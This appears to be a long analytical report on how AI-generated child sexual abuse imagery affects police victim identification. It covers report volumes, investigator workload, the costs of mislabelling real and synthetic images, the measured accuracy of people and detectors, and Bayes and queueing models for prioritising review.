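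Companies have some reason to be cautious about such notes. An employee of one platform said that a wrong guess in a report could damage a later prosecution. But an officer told Grossman and colleagues that another platform had listed an account's password changes without writing that it suspected a hack, so he felt obliged to investigate the owner. A third company included its suspicions in its reports, along with repeated reminders to verify them, and police found these reports exceptionally helpful.

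McNulty acknowledged that Meta's reports had improved over the previous two years or so. But she also described a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports in 2024, so it isn't clear how steady the improvement has been.

If McNulty's two-thirds figure is right, many units did skip weak reports, by refusing tips from Meta, the company that sent the most. That would have saved them a great deal of work on memes, but they would also have missed any single-image reports in those tips that could have led them to a child.

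### Detectives, laboratories and money

Congress gave the 61 task forces $40.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about $45 for each report they received. State and local agencies contribute staff, but the task forces also have to train other officers and run undercover investigations. NCMEC received $41.4 million for 15 programmes, including the CyberTipline. According to Pfefferkorn, a Senate committee proposed in July 2024 raising the federal budget for missing and exploited children by $4 million, to $107 million, while the House bill left it unchanged.

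A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. Over about 230 working days, that is nearly nine a day, which leaves less than an hour for each and no time for existing cases. In that hour, the detective has to read the report, decide whether it describes a crime and work out which police force should handle it, which can take several subpoenas. A local officer with 240 reports a year, all of them actionable, also felt overwhelmed.

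Hiring more detectives would only partly help. "I could have ten of me," one task force officer told Grossman and colleagues, but the officer would still need people to carry out searches, interview everyone involved and examine the seized devices. That work takes about six months for one tip, and identifying victims takes longer. In 2023, the US Department of Justice also named limited forensic resources as a cause of delay. By contrast, the few prosecutors the researchers interviewed seemed to have manageable caseloads.

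Experienced staff are also scarce. Many people who join a task force find the work too distressing and leave, and local police may rotate to other duties after a year. NCMEC loses technical staff to companies that pay more.

Most CyberTipline reports go to countries outside the United States, where police often have fewer means to investigate them. Belgium received about 15,000 in 2021, and only 40% contained anything illegal under Belgian law. Another country received 40,000 reports, which led to 150 search warrants. Foreign police who need more data from an American company generally have to request it through a treaty procedure, which one investigator said takes one to two years. By 2024, only Britain and Australia had agreements that let them request data from the companies directly. In one African country, senior officials were unwilling to let officers ignore viral images, so police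 could not triage their reports at all.

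## What does a synthetic image cost an investigation?

When British police examined a suspect's computer, their main job used to be sorting the abuse images by severity. Now they also have to work out which ones AI produced. Mike Frend, a supervisor in a UK covert intelligence team on online child abuse, described this change in an interview for *Generative AI*, a 2024 study by Bracket Foundation and Value for Good, prepared with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. Seized devices often contain hundreds of thousands of images. British law covers both real and AI-generated abuse images, but officers still have to find out whether an unfamiliar picture shows a child who needs protection.

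Technology companies flag few AI-generated files for investigators. Of the files they reported from 2023 to 2025, they marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated, compared with the 158,000 that NCMEC staff identified.

If investigators mistake an AI image for a photograph, they can send specialists looking for a child who does not exist. The opposite mistake, treating a photograph as an AI image, can mean that nobody looks for the real child in it.

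### Searching for a child who does not exist

Suppose police find a set of convincing AI images of an unknown girl in a bedroom. The files are new, so hash matching finds nothing, and the shared databases contain no other pictures of her. Police would get the same results if she were a real, newly discovered victim. Specialists might study the furniture, upload the series to INTERPOL's database and ask colleagues abroad about a brand that the software made up. They couldn't tell from their lack of progress that the girl wasn't real, because searches for real children often fail too.

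Europol's April 2026 task force spent roughly one specialist's working day on each dataset. A synthetic set that passed as genuine would have wasted about a day there, and national police might have spent much longer on it afterwards. Tens of thousands of series show unidentified children, so the specialist could have spent that time trying to identify a real child. Mislabelling a synthetic set as real can therefore also harm a real child, though nobody will be able to tell which one.

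A single offender can produce a great deal of this material. In summer 2026 a court in Achern, in south-western Germany, sentenced a man to one year and four months in prison for making at least 15,000 abuse images and videos with AI, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kindesmissbrauch mit KI* (2026). That total is more than three times the average number of files in a request to NCMEC's victim identification programme. At ten seconds per file, an officer would need about 42 hours just to view them.

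Thorsten Nees, a prosecutor at the state's cybercrime centre, told the newspaper that typed prompts and proof of a file's origin are especially useful for recognising AI images. Police may find the prompts if they seize the maker's computer, but probably won't if they find the same pictures on a downloader's phone. One person's images can therefore take other investigators more time than they take the police who catch him.

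In other cases the child is real but no longer in danger. Olivia is the IWF's name for a survivor who was abused by someone she trusted between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders share AI models built to produce new abuse images of her. The IWF's analysts know her well, but an officer who doesn't might see a small girl suffering abuse that isn't in any database. One offender shared models of 128 victims, so even experienced analysts could struggle to recognise everyone.

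Offenders also use AI to make adults look like children. The adult in the picture may be a real victim, but police who search schools and missing-child records will not find her.

### Leaving a real child unsought

When investigators wrongly label a real photograph as synthetic, they save time at first because they stop looking for the child. The mistake is hard to discover because they may never have a reason to look at the photograph again, whereas a fruitless search at least leaves a record of the work.

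The mistake can also spread through hash matching, because reviewers may not re-examine later copies of a wrongly labelled file and correct the label. NCMEC reviews a file three times before sharing its hash, which would catch some of these errors if the reviews also covered synthetic labels. The reviews would help less if the same misleading flaw in the image fooled every reviewer.

Phil Attwood and Simon Bailey of the Child Rescue Coalition, a child-protection organisation, told Bracket Foundation and Value for Good that offenders could edit genuine abuse images to look AI-made and then claim they had not known the child was real. Neither gave an example of police missing a child this way, but the possibility is a good reason not to abandon a search just because a picture contains an apparent sign of AI.

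Mislabeling a real image as synthetic is much worse for children than mislabeling a synthetic image as real. Police can limit a fruitless search by setting a deadline, but a child nobody is looking for may be abused for years. Still, treating every doubtful file as real would leave investigators less time for children they know are real.

### Real abuse with false details

Sometimes an image is accurately labeled "AI-generated" but a real child still needs rescuing. Pforzheimer-Zeitung lists several kinds of AI CSAM, one of which is existing abuse material with another person's face inserted. If police trace the face, they may find a second child whose photograph the offender took from the internet. That child is a victim too, and the family should know about the image. But the parents may truthfully say that their child was never in the room shown, and police could then close the case without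 looking for the child abused in the original material.

The first AI abuse videos that the IWF saw combined real and false elements the other way round. Offenders had put a known victim's face on an adult actor in a pornographic film. The room and the body were real, but neither had anything to do with the child, so an investigator who tried to trace the background would be looking for a film set. Both kinds of file are face swaps, and even if a detector correctly identified them as such, police would not know from that result which one contained a child in need of rescue.

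The IWF has also seen offenders on forums exchange advice on altering other recognisable features of real abuse images, including the setting, so that police cannot identify the people or the place. One such detail, a stuffed rabbit, led Dutch police to Robert Mikelsons. The IWF does not describe a rescue that failed because of these alterations, but police would find such a case hard to recognise unless they later obtained the original picture.

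But its analysts have seen abuse imagery that offenders sharpened with AI. This can mislead police even if the offender only wanted a clearer picture. Software cannot recover details that the camera never recorded, so it fills them in with plausible guesses. A specialist could spend hours trying to trace the lettering on a box or the pattern on a curtain that the software generated. Sharpening may also make old abuse look recent. Comparing the copy with the original would resolve both problems, but the software may have changed the file too much for hash matching to link them.

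*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) warns that mixing real and synthetic material can hide where an image came from and make victims harder to identify. Frend said police would like software that produces a "heat map" of an image, showing which parts are probably real and which AI has changed. For victim identification, this would be much more useful than a single verdict on the whole file, because if only the face were false, specialists could still look for clues in the room.

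### The people behind synthetic images

Police may have to look for a real child even when an abuse image is obviously fake. Løndal and Edvardsen (2026) report in *Politiet ser en økning av KI-generert overgrepsmateriale* that Thea Muri, a police investigator in the Norwegian town of Skien, showed journalists an AI abuse image of a girl with a devil-like figure. It was clearly not a photograph, but police found it much harder to establish whether the girl existed. Muri said some of the material police receive is entirely artificial, while some incorporates pictures of real children.

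NCMEC's count of more than 275 identified victims of AI CSAM is the clearest evidence that these children are not rare exceptions. The count is a minimum because it excludes children nobody has identified. It also doesn't show how many children were rescued. NCMEC does not say exactly how many of the offenders had direct access to the child, or how many had also physically abused them. A classmate with a "nudify" app and a father who abuses his daughter could both have direct access, but they would require very different responses.

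Frend said British police had identified offenders who made AI abuse images, and AI models of particular children, at the request of the children's fathers, uncles and neighbours. Such an image can be an excellent lead to the customer. Police who identify the child can look for him among the adults around the child, and police who catch the maker may find him through messages or payments. The request shows that the customer has a sexual interest in a child he may see every day, though it does not prove that he has touched the child.

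Hugh Nelson, who was convicted in Britain in 2024, turned everyday photographs of real children into abuse imagery, which he sold or gave away. Investigators would gain nothing by searching for the room in such a picture, but they would still have reason to investigate the buyers and the source photographs.

Wholly synthetic material can also lead police to suspects. In February 2025 Europol supported police from 19 countries in an operation against a group that distributed such material. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people, according to the IWF. Europol said gaps in national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

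People who have AI CSAM often have genuine material as well. David Haddad, a forensic examiner with the Phoenix police, said in 2024 that he had never had a case that involved only AI CSAM. A Quebec man sentenced in 2023 for making synthetic abuse material also had a large collection of other CSAM. So police who arrest someone over an AI image may find photographs of children nobody has yet identified.

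It is much less clear how many of these people abuse children themselves. In a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, which the IWF cites, 37% of 5,171 anonymous respondents said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing CSAM. That figure can't be applied to people who make AI images, because respondents chose whether to answer and the survey took place before AI image generators became widely available. Mirko Heim, another prosecutor at the German cybercrime centre, believes that each AI image can lower the inhibition against abusing a child, but he gave no figures. The evidence that some makers and customers have access to real children is stronger than the evidence that AI images turn people into abusers, and it is reason enough for police to investigate them.

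### Evidence on the time lost

The IWF says that distinguishing AI images from photographs takes significant time and resources and delays help for children in immediate danger. Its analysts are experts on the images, but they don't run police investigations, and they rely on other sources for this claim. The IWF cites an article by the campaign group Our Rescue for the delays, and a 2023 report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute for the risk that police will miss real children or divert resources to synthetic ones. The IWF doesn't say how many hours are spent or how many rescues are delayed.

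In April and May 2024, the consultancy Value for Good ran an anonymous survey of 107 police officers in 28 countries for a study with UNICRI. About 70% found AI-generated material difficult to identify, while about 30% said identifying it was possible. Some 79% said they did not have enough training to recognise it. More than half had already come across AI CSAM in their work. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that 56% of officers had encountered "nudify" tools used on minors.

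The survey had fewer than four officers per country on average, and the study does not describe them as representative. One of the statements they responded to was "It is difficult for law enforcement to distinguish which CSAM is AI-generated". People tend to agree with survey statements, so a neutral question might have produced a lower figure. But the survey took place before realistic AI abuse videos became common in 2025, and identifying AI-generated material has probably become harder since.

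The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Officers in Britain, Canada and Nigeria found AI CSAM difficult to distinguish, while those in Portugal, who had mostly seen the output of "nudify" apps, found it easy. Bracket Foundation and Value for Good point out that some officers may find the task easy because they don't realise that other files they see are AI-generated.

According to Frend, looking for visible mistakes, such as the wrong number of fingers, took analysts extra time but was fairly easy in 2023. As those mistakes disappeared, the checks became slower and less reliable. Officers also suffer more psychological harm the longer they look at an abuse image. Many people already leave this work because it is so distressing, so closer scrutiny could lead a team to lose experienced staff as well as time.

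More recent statements from Germany and Norway are consistent with this. Nees said in October 2026 that AI images were becoming harder to recognise, and Muri said the same month that it was very difficult to tell whether the children in them were real. Neither said how long the checks took.

Norway's national criminal investigation service, Kripos, had recorded 395 cases of AI-generated abuse material by mid-October, about ten a week and already more than in all of 2025, according to Løndal and Edvardsen. Such material accounts for over 10% of abuse tips in Muri's district, which receives more tips about it than any other. These tips could take up much less than 10% of investigators' time if most are obvious fakes of fictional children, or much more if many show a realistic child whom nobody can identify.

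The claim that synthetic images delay rescues is therefore based on testimony and inference. The inference is reasonable because there are few specialists, the backlog is long, and officers in several countries describe the same difficulty. But these accounts don't establish even roughly how much time a typical team loses.

A police force could measure part of the burden by recording how long specialists spend on each unfamiliar series and what it turns out to show. It would need to include the series they never resolve, since the most convincing fakes may be among them. The effect on rescues would be harder to measure, but the force could record how long each series of a real child waited for a specialist and how many synthetic series the team worked on in the meantime.

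## How well can people and software tell real from synthetic?

Investigators in Britain, Germany and Norway say AI images are hard to recognise. Researchers have measured how hard, but almost always with ordinary pictures and videos. In recent experiments, people judged between 54% and 85% of images correctly. Detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made or altered a file, can be almost perfect on one collection of files and no better than chance on another.

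### Measuring accuracy

A detector usually gives each file a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a file counts as AI-made. Suppose a detector gives three AI images scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two photographs scores of 0.6 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, it labels two of the AI images and one of the photographs as AI-made.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
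| Sensitivity | Share of AI-made files that the detector labels as AI-made | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| False positive rate | Share of genuine files that it labels as AI-made | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| AUC | Share of all pairs of one AI-made and one genuine file in which the AI-made file has the higher score | 5 of 6, or 0.83 |

AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A detector that ranks every AI-made file above every genuine one has an AUC of 1, and one that scores files at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

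AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the threshold is well chosen. In the example, raising the threshold to 0.7 would correctly classify the photograph as real without missing any more AI images, but the AUC would still be 0.83. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, as the more practical measure. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake detectors, AUC and a score based on the detectors' decisions agreed closely for most models but differed for some.

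In victim identification, a false positive occurs when a detector labels a photograph of a real child as AI-made. This mistake is far more dangerous than missing an AI image, but overall accuracy counts the two equally, so a police force choosing a detector also needs to know its false positive rate.

### What people can see

The highest and lowest scores for people both come from tests of portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, a mix of photographs and images from two AI generators available in July 2025. On average, they got 85% right. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people got only 54% right.

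The choice of images probably explains most of the difference, since Pavão deliberately used difficult ones. Many of Kim and Kim's participants said they had relied on texture or a painting-like look, and they scored a few percentage points higher than the rest. Some of the AI portraits in that test probably still had visible signs of being AI-generated.

Two larger experiments had results in between. In an online test described in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, more than 50,000 people correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of results from Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz in August 2024. Some 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were correct. Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes.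 The researchers had included both easy and difficult AI images, and they expected people to do worse with newer generators.

The quiz's totals imply that players mistook about 40% of the genuine photographs for AI images. Only three of the roughly 1,000 pictures were judged correctly less than 20% of the time, and all three were genuine. The hardest was a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6% of players judged correctly. Its colours looked unnatural, and a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. An investigator who relies on a picture's general look could dismiss a genuine abuse photograph for similar reasons.

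Expecting fakes may make this mistake more likely. Participants in the Kellogg experiment began by calling 63% of images fake, but this tendency weakened after they had seen a few, according to *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the paper on the results.

With video, people are more likely to accept a fake as genuine. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of a person speaking. Participants correctly identified 76% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video generators. They identified about 70% and 75% of the fakes from two other collections, so the newer fakes seem to have been harder to detect.

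Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study did better than chance overall. They called 52.6% of the AI clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, whereas people who were guessing would have called both fake equally often. The paper's description of 52.6% as near chance is therefore too pessimistic. Participants recognised 77% of the clips from the easiest generator. On another set they recognised only 25%, which is no better than guessing because they called about the same share of real clips fake.

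Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 36 clips of historical scenes, films and nature. Participants judged 60% of the clips correctly. They recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image but only 43% of those generated from text, whereas Shykula and colleagues found animated stills harder to recognise. Sarfraz and colleagues had only six clips of each kind, and the two teams used largely different generators, so neither result can safely be generalised.

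The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that people often do no better than chance at recognising deepfakes. In most of these experiments they did noticeably better, though the most convincing material reduced them to guessing. They still made far too many mistakes for anyone to stop looking for a child because one person glanced at a picture and thought it was fake.

### Experience, training and outside knowledge

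Some people are much better than others at telling real images from synthetic ones. In the Kellogg experiment, 15,205 people judged at least ten images, and 34% of them got at least nine of their first ten right. If everyone had the same 75% chance of judging each image correctly, only about 24% would have done that well.

In Kim and Kim's experiment, people who often saw AI images did better, as did people who were confident they could recognise them. Older participants did worse, especially on phones. *Human vs. AI* (2024) also found that people with more experience viewing and making AI images were better at recognising them, and suggested that the skill could be trained. But people who are good at spotting AI images may take more interest in them, so these correlations don't prove that practice helps.

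Evidence on training is mixed. Pavão's participants improved little when they repeated the test. Kim and Kim conclude from earlier research that lists of telltale signs may be of little use but that practice with feedback sometimes helps. Feedback is hard to provide in child protection because analysts often never learn whether they were right.

Kim and Kim's confident participants were more accurate on average, but *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* (2026) cites experiments in which people's confidence had little to do with whether they were right. Both findings can be true, because someone who is generally good at the task can still be sure of a wrong answer. A supervisor therefore shouldn't treat an analyst's certainty about a particular file as evidence.

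There is less research on professionals. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that trained analysts judge at least 90% of difficult files correctly. They based this on their own labelling team, whose leader checked a sample of the other members' work and disagreed with less than 10% of it. This is indirect evidence, because two people can agree and both be wrong. The team also excluded files it could not classify.

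Besides examining the files, the team also searched for the original source, compared clips with full-length recordings and read articles by professional fact-checkers. Someone examining a new abuse image usually has none of this material to consult. The shared police databases may contain the original of an altered file, but they don't help if the file is the first known image of the child.

The IWF's analysts also sometimes recognise an AI image only because they know the victim's history. This can be better evidence than anything visible in the picture, but it works only for children the analysts already know. Even then, a new photograph of a known victim could be real and show abuse that police never learned about.

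### What detectors look for

Developers train a detector on many files already labelled as real or AI-made, and it learns patterns that distinguish the two. According to *Human vs. AI*, people mainly look at distinct objects in a picture, whereas the detector in that study responded mostly to fine detail and the edges of objects. The areas that people and the detector relied on did not overlap significantly. Some video detectors score individual frames and average the results, while others also examine changes between frames.

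Roca and colleagues note that nobody fully understands which features detectors use. An investigator who receives a high score may therefore be unable to tell whether it reflects a sign of AI generation or an incidental feature that was common among the AI images in the training data.

A new generator can leave traces that differ from those a detector has learned. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors that their developers had trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. On a more recent collection of face manipulations, the detectors had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94. On the new, fully generated videos, their AUCs fell to between 0.44 and 0.70, and the previously best detector fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. One detector had an AUC of only 0.14 for clips from a particular generator, meaning that in 86% of pairs of one real and one AI clip, it rated the AI clip as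 more likely to be genuine.

Retraining helps, but unevenly. The researchers retrained one of the better detectors on clips from a single new generator, and its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. It reached at least 0.93 on three commercial generators it had not trained on. Retraining on clips from a second generator instead barely changed the average, and using a third lowered it to 0.72. A developer who promises regular updates therefore can't be sure that each one will cover the next generator. Test scores also become outdated because they reflect only the generators that were available when researchers built the test, according to *AIGI-26* (2026), a collection of recent AI images for testing detectors.

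*VendorBench-100* cites studies in which detectors did much worse on files that had been compressed or resized. Both processes can remove the fine detail that some detectors rely on. Abuse images often circulate for years, so many copies will have lost some of that detail by the time they reach police.

Partly altered files, such as a recording of real abuse with a false face, are particularly difficult for both software and people to recognise, which is a serious weakness for victim identification. Chandra and colleagues found that the accuracy of video detectors was 31% lower when a video contained both real and fake faces, and 17% lower when the alteration was somewhere other than a face. Most of these detectors are built on the assumption that the entire video is fake and the signs will be in the faces. In Microsoft's quiz, players recognised fewer than half of the photographs in which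 AI had replaced a single object.

People and detectors tend to fail on different files. Several detectors found the clips that were hardest for Shykula's participants relatively easy, and the clips that people recognised most often were among the hardest for software. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May – For Now* cites earlier research in which groups of people did better when they could see a detector's predictions. This is a good reason to use detectors alongside analysts, but the benefit depends on analysts knowing when to overrule the software.

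### Laboratory scores and files from the real world

In 2024, Chandra and colleagues made the clearest comparison of how detectors perform in laboratory tests and in real use. They collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possible fakes on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. They tested freely available detectors on these files and compared the results with the detectors' scores on the datasets used in their original publications.

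| Detector | Type of file | AUC on original test files | AUC on files from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 |

The files were probably harder to classify than a random selection from the internet, because people often submitted ones they couldn't judge themselves. But investigators would also want help mainly with difficult files, so the right-hand column is the better guide to what they could expect from software of that generation.

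Other detectors' performance has dropped less. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one that had an AUC of about 0.99 on controlled collections and scored about 80% on WildDeepfake, a set of videos from the internet.

Commercial products did better in the 2024 test. Chandra and colleagues tried 22 models from seven companies. The best accuracy was 82% for images, 78% for video and 89% for audio. The audio figure may be too high because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. None of the models reached the 90% accuracy the researchers estimated for analysts.

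Some of the commercial detectors' advantage may have come from careful set-up. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) improved the settings of one of the free image detectors and reached 81% on the same collection, 18 percentage points more than Chandra and colleagues got from that approach.

The best commercial image detector was 82% accurate, and most of its errors were fakes it missed. It found 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies a false positive rate of about 1%. If it did as well on abuse imagery, it would miss many synthetic files but would rarely label a photograph of a real child as fake. How useful that would be depends on how many files in the queue are synthetic.

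A test from October 2026 suggests that detectors still perform worse in the field than in the laboratory. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten specialised image detectors scored lower on this collection than their own averages across eight other tests, with accuracy on fakes and on genuine images weighted equally. Most of the detectors also missed small local edits, even when they correctly accepted the original photograph.

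For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors tested gave the wrong answer. Police therefore can't rely on a majority vote among several detectors. If the detectors share a weakness, their agreement adds little evidence that a picture is genuine.

Vendors' own accuracy figures need particular caution. Roca and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, report that a detector their team is developing is more than 95% accurate on both real and AI images. The AI images in the quiz came from generators available by August 2024. *VendorBench-100* reports that accuracy in the 2024 field test was markedly lower than vendors advertised.

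### Tests on abuse imagery

It is unclear whether any of these scores would hold for AI CSAM, because most researchers can't lawfully possess abuse imagery to test on. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, explain that developers of protective tools usually test them on substitutes, such as adult nudity or harmless pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that good results on substitutes may not carry over, so researchers could overstate a tool's accuracy or miss an important way it fails.

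Accuracy on abuse images is likely to differ from accuracy on other images. Many genuine abuse photographs are old, grainy or badly lit, and a detector trained on clean pictures may misclassify them as AI-generated because of these flaws. Offenders also adapt models to produce abuse images, and a detector's developer may never have seen those models' output. On the other hand, abuse images show people, and players of Microsoft's quiz found pictures of people easier to judge than landscapes. Only a test on abuse images could show how much each factor matters.

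A new British law may eventually make more testing possible. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations could also use the scheme to repeat, on real material, experiments that others had done with substitutes. The scheme is not yet in operation, and the United States has no equivalent.

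Some organisations can already handle the material needed to test detectors. The IWF, for example, has legal permission to view and keep abuse imagery, and it has long helped technology companies develop and train safety tools. A test would also need files whose origin is certain. If analysts had labelled the files by eye, a detector could score well by repeating their mistakes. Police could avoid this by using photographs of children they have since identified and AI images from computers where they also found the prompts.

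The US Department of Homeland Security has tried a commercial detector in child exploitation investigations. Its Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency paid $150,000 for agents to use a tool from Hive, one of the companies in the 2024 field test, according to a contract record published by HigherGov (2025), a database of US government purchases. The order ran from 30 September to 30 December 2025.

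The agency bought the tool without competitive bidding. In its written justification, which HigherGov summarises, the agency described a three-month trial at the department's Cyber Crimes Center and said automated analysis would let staff focus on cases with real victims. It also cited a large increase in incidents reported by NCMEC. If it meant AI-related reports from the first half of 2025, most of that increase came from Amazon's scans of training data.

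Neither Hive nor the agency appears to have published any results. The contract record lists the order as complete, but it last changed on 19 September 2025, before the trial began, so the label shows only that the period has ended. The 2024 field test doesn't help either, because Chandra and colleagues had agreed to keep each vendor's results anonymous.

Staff who use the tool to concentrate on real victims will give less attention to files it labels as synthetic. The agency would therefore need to know how often the tool mislabels genuine abuse photographs as synthetic, especially old, compressed or partly altered ones. The tool could be accurate overall and still perform poorly on those photographs.

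## How should an overloaded team order its queue?

A team that uses a detector to find real victims faster has to decide whether to discard the files flagged as synthetic, review them last or review them with everything else. The right choice depends on how many of the flagged files are real photographs of children. That number depends on the detector's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of files in the queue that are synthetic.

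### What a flag means

Suppose a team receives 10,000 new files and has a detector that catches 95% of synthetic files and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. These numbers are illustrative, and most detectors have done worse in field tests.

If 1% of a 10,000-file queue is synthetic, the detector flags 95 of the 100 synthetic files and 198 of the 9,900 real ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files are real. If half the queue is synthetic, the same detector flags 4,750 synthetic files and 100 real ones, so only about 2% of the flagged files are real.

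| Share of the queue that is synthetic | Synthetic files flagged | Real files flagged | Share of flagged files that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 67.6% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 28.6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2.1% |
| 95% | 9,025 | 10 | 0.11% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the last column directly. Call the base rate b, the detector's sensitivity s and its false positive rate f. A file picked at random is real and flagged with probability f(1 − b), and synthetic and flagged with probability sb. The probability that a flagged file is real is therefore:

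P(real | flagged) = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]

With a base rate of 1%, this is 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.0095), or 67.6%.

Recognised AI files made up about 1% of the material that reached NCMEC and the IWF in 2025, and about 5% of the IWF's videos. In queues like these, a flag from this detector would be a poor reason to stop looking for a child.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to how much synthetic material a team receives. In the first row, the detector flags almost 3% of the queue, about three times the true share. A team that knows the detector's error rates can correct for this, but when synthetic files are rare, a small mistake in those rates can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.93% of real files instead of 2%, it would produce the same 293 flags from a queue with no synthetic files.

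The base rate of synthetic files also differs between sources. The computer of someone who makes AI images may contain thousands of synthetic files and few photographs, while a collection that police seized ten years ago contains no output from modern image generators. A file with a given detector score is much more likely to be synthetic if it comes from that computer than if it comes from the old collection, so a team should estimate the base rate separately for each source.

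### When a file is worth reviewing

Reviewing a file costs staff time, and skipping it risks missing a victim. Let p be the probability that the file is real, C the cost of a review and M the cost of missing a victim. Skipping the file costs pM on average, so the team should review it when pM is greater than C, or when:

p > C / M

If missing a victim is as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, a file is worth reviewing when it is more than 0.1% likely to be real. When half the queue is synthetic, a flagged file is 2.1% likely to be real, about 20 times that threshold. Discarding all 4,850 flagged files would save 4,850 reviews but miss 100 victims, which is as bad as 100,000 wasted reviews.

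The team could discard flagged files from that queue only if the detector's false positive rate were below about 0.1%, or fewer than five of the 5,000 real files. If only 1% of the queue were synthetic, the rate would have to be below about 0.001%, or one real file in 100,000. The detector's current 2% rate would be low enough only if more than about 95% of the queue were synthetic.

Even the 0.1% rate would be hard to verify. A police force would have to run the detector on about 3,000 photographs of real victims with no false flags to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. The photographs would also have to resemble those in the queue.

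Counting one missed victim as equal to 1,000 reviews is a value judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. If half the queue is synthetic, discarding flagged files would make sense only if a missed victim counted as equal to fewer than 49 reviews.

A more serious objection is that the rule assumes reviewing any real file would help a child. Often the child is already safe, or the picture contains no usable clue. If reviewing a real file helps a child one time in ten, the average harm from skipping one falls to the equivalent of 100 reviews, and the threshold rises to 1%, which is still below 2.1%. If it helps one time in 50, the threshold is 5%, and the team should skip the flagged files. Police don't know how often a review helps. On the other hand, synthetic files can also lead police to children, and the rule doesn't count that benefit.

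An overloaded team can't review every file above the threshold, so it also has to choose an order, and an imperfect detector can be very useful for this. Suppose half of the 10,000 files are synthetic, the detector leaves 5,150 unflagged, and the team has time to review only that many. It would reach about 2,575 real files by picking at random, but 4,900 by reviewing the unflagged files first.

The detector helps very little when synthetic files are rare. If 1% of files are synthetic, the same 5,150 reviews would reach about 5,099 real files in random order and 5,147 with the detector. A team with so few synthetic files would gain more from information about which real children are in danger now. The probability that a file is real is only one reason to review it early. A picture flagged as synthetic but sent with a message about a child in the sender's home should be reviewed before an unflagged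 picture with no such sign.

### How delays build up

A team that leaves flagged files until last may not have time for them. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to work out whether it will. The paper, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, is about software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's list, but its method applies to any tool that sorts a queue with a yes-or-no label.

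In their simplest model, files arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and one reviewer can clear an average of μ a day, in order of arrival. The ratio λ/μ, written ρ, is the share of capacity in use. The probability of finding exactly n files waiting or under review is ρⁿ(1 − ρ), so the average number is ρ/(1 − ρ). Little's law, a general result about queues, states that this average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each file spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives:

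average delay = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a team that can clear 100 files a day, the delay, including the review itself, is 0.1 day when 90 files arrive daily and a full day when 99 do. The nine extra files, which could be convincing synthetic images, make the delay ten times as long. Even a small share of AI material can therefore cause long delays for a team already near its limit.

With 110 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing, by 10 files a day or 2,300 over 230 working days. By then, a new file would wait 23 days if the team worked in order of arrival.

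Ranking files doesn't let the team clear more of them. Suppose 99 files arrive each day and the team always reviews the 50 high-priority files before the 49 low-priority ones. On average, high-priority files are finished 0.02 day after they arrive and low-priority files two days after. The average for all files is one day, as it would be without ranking.

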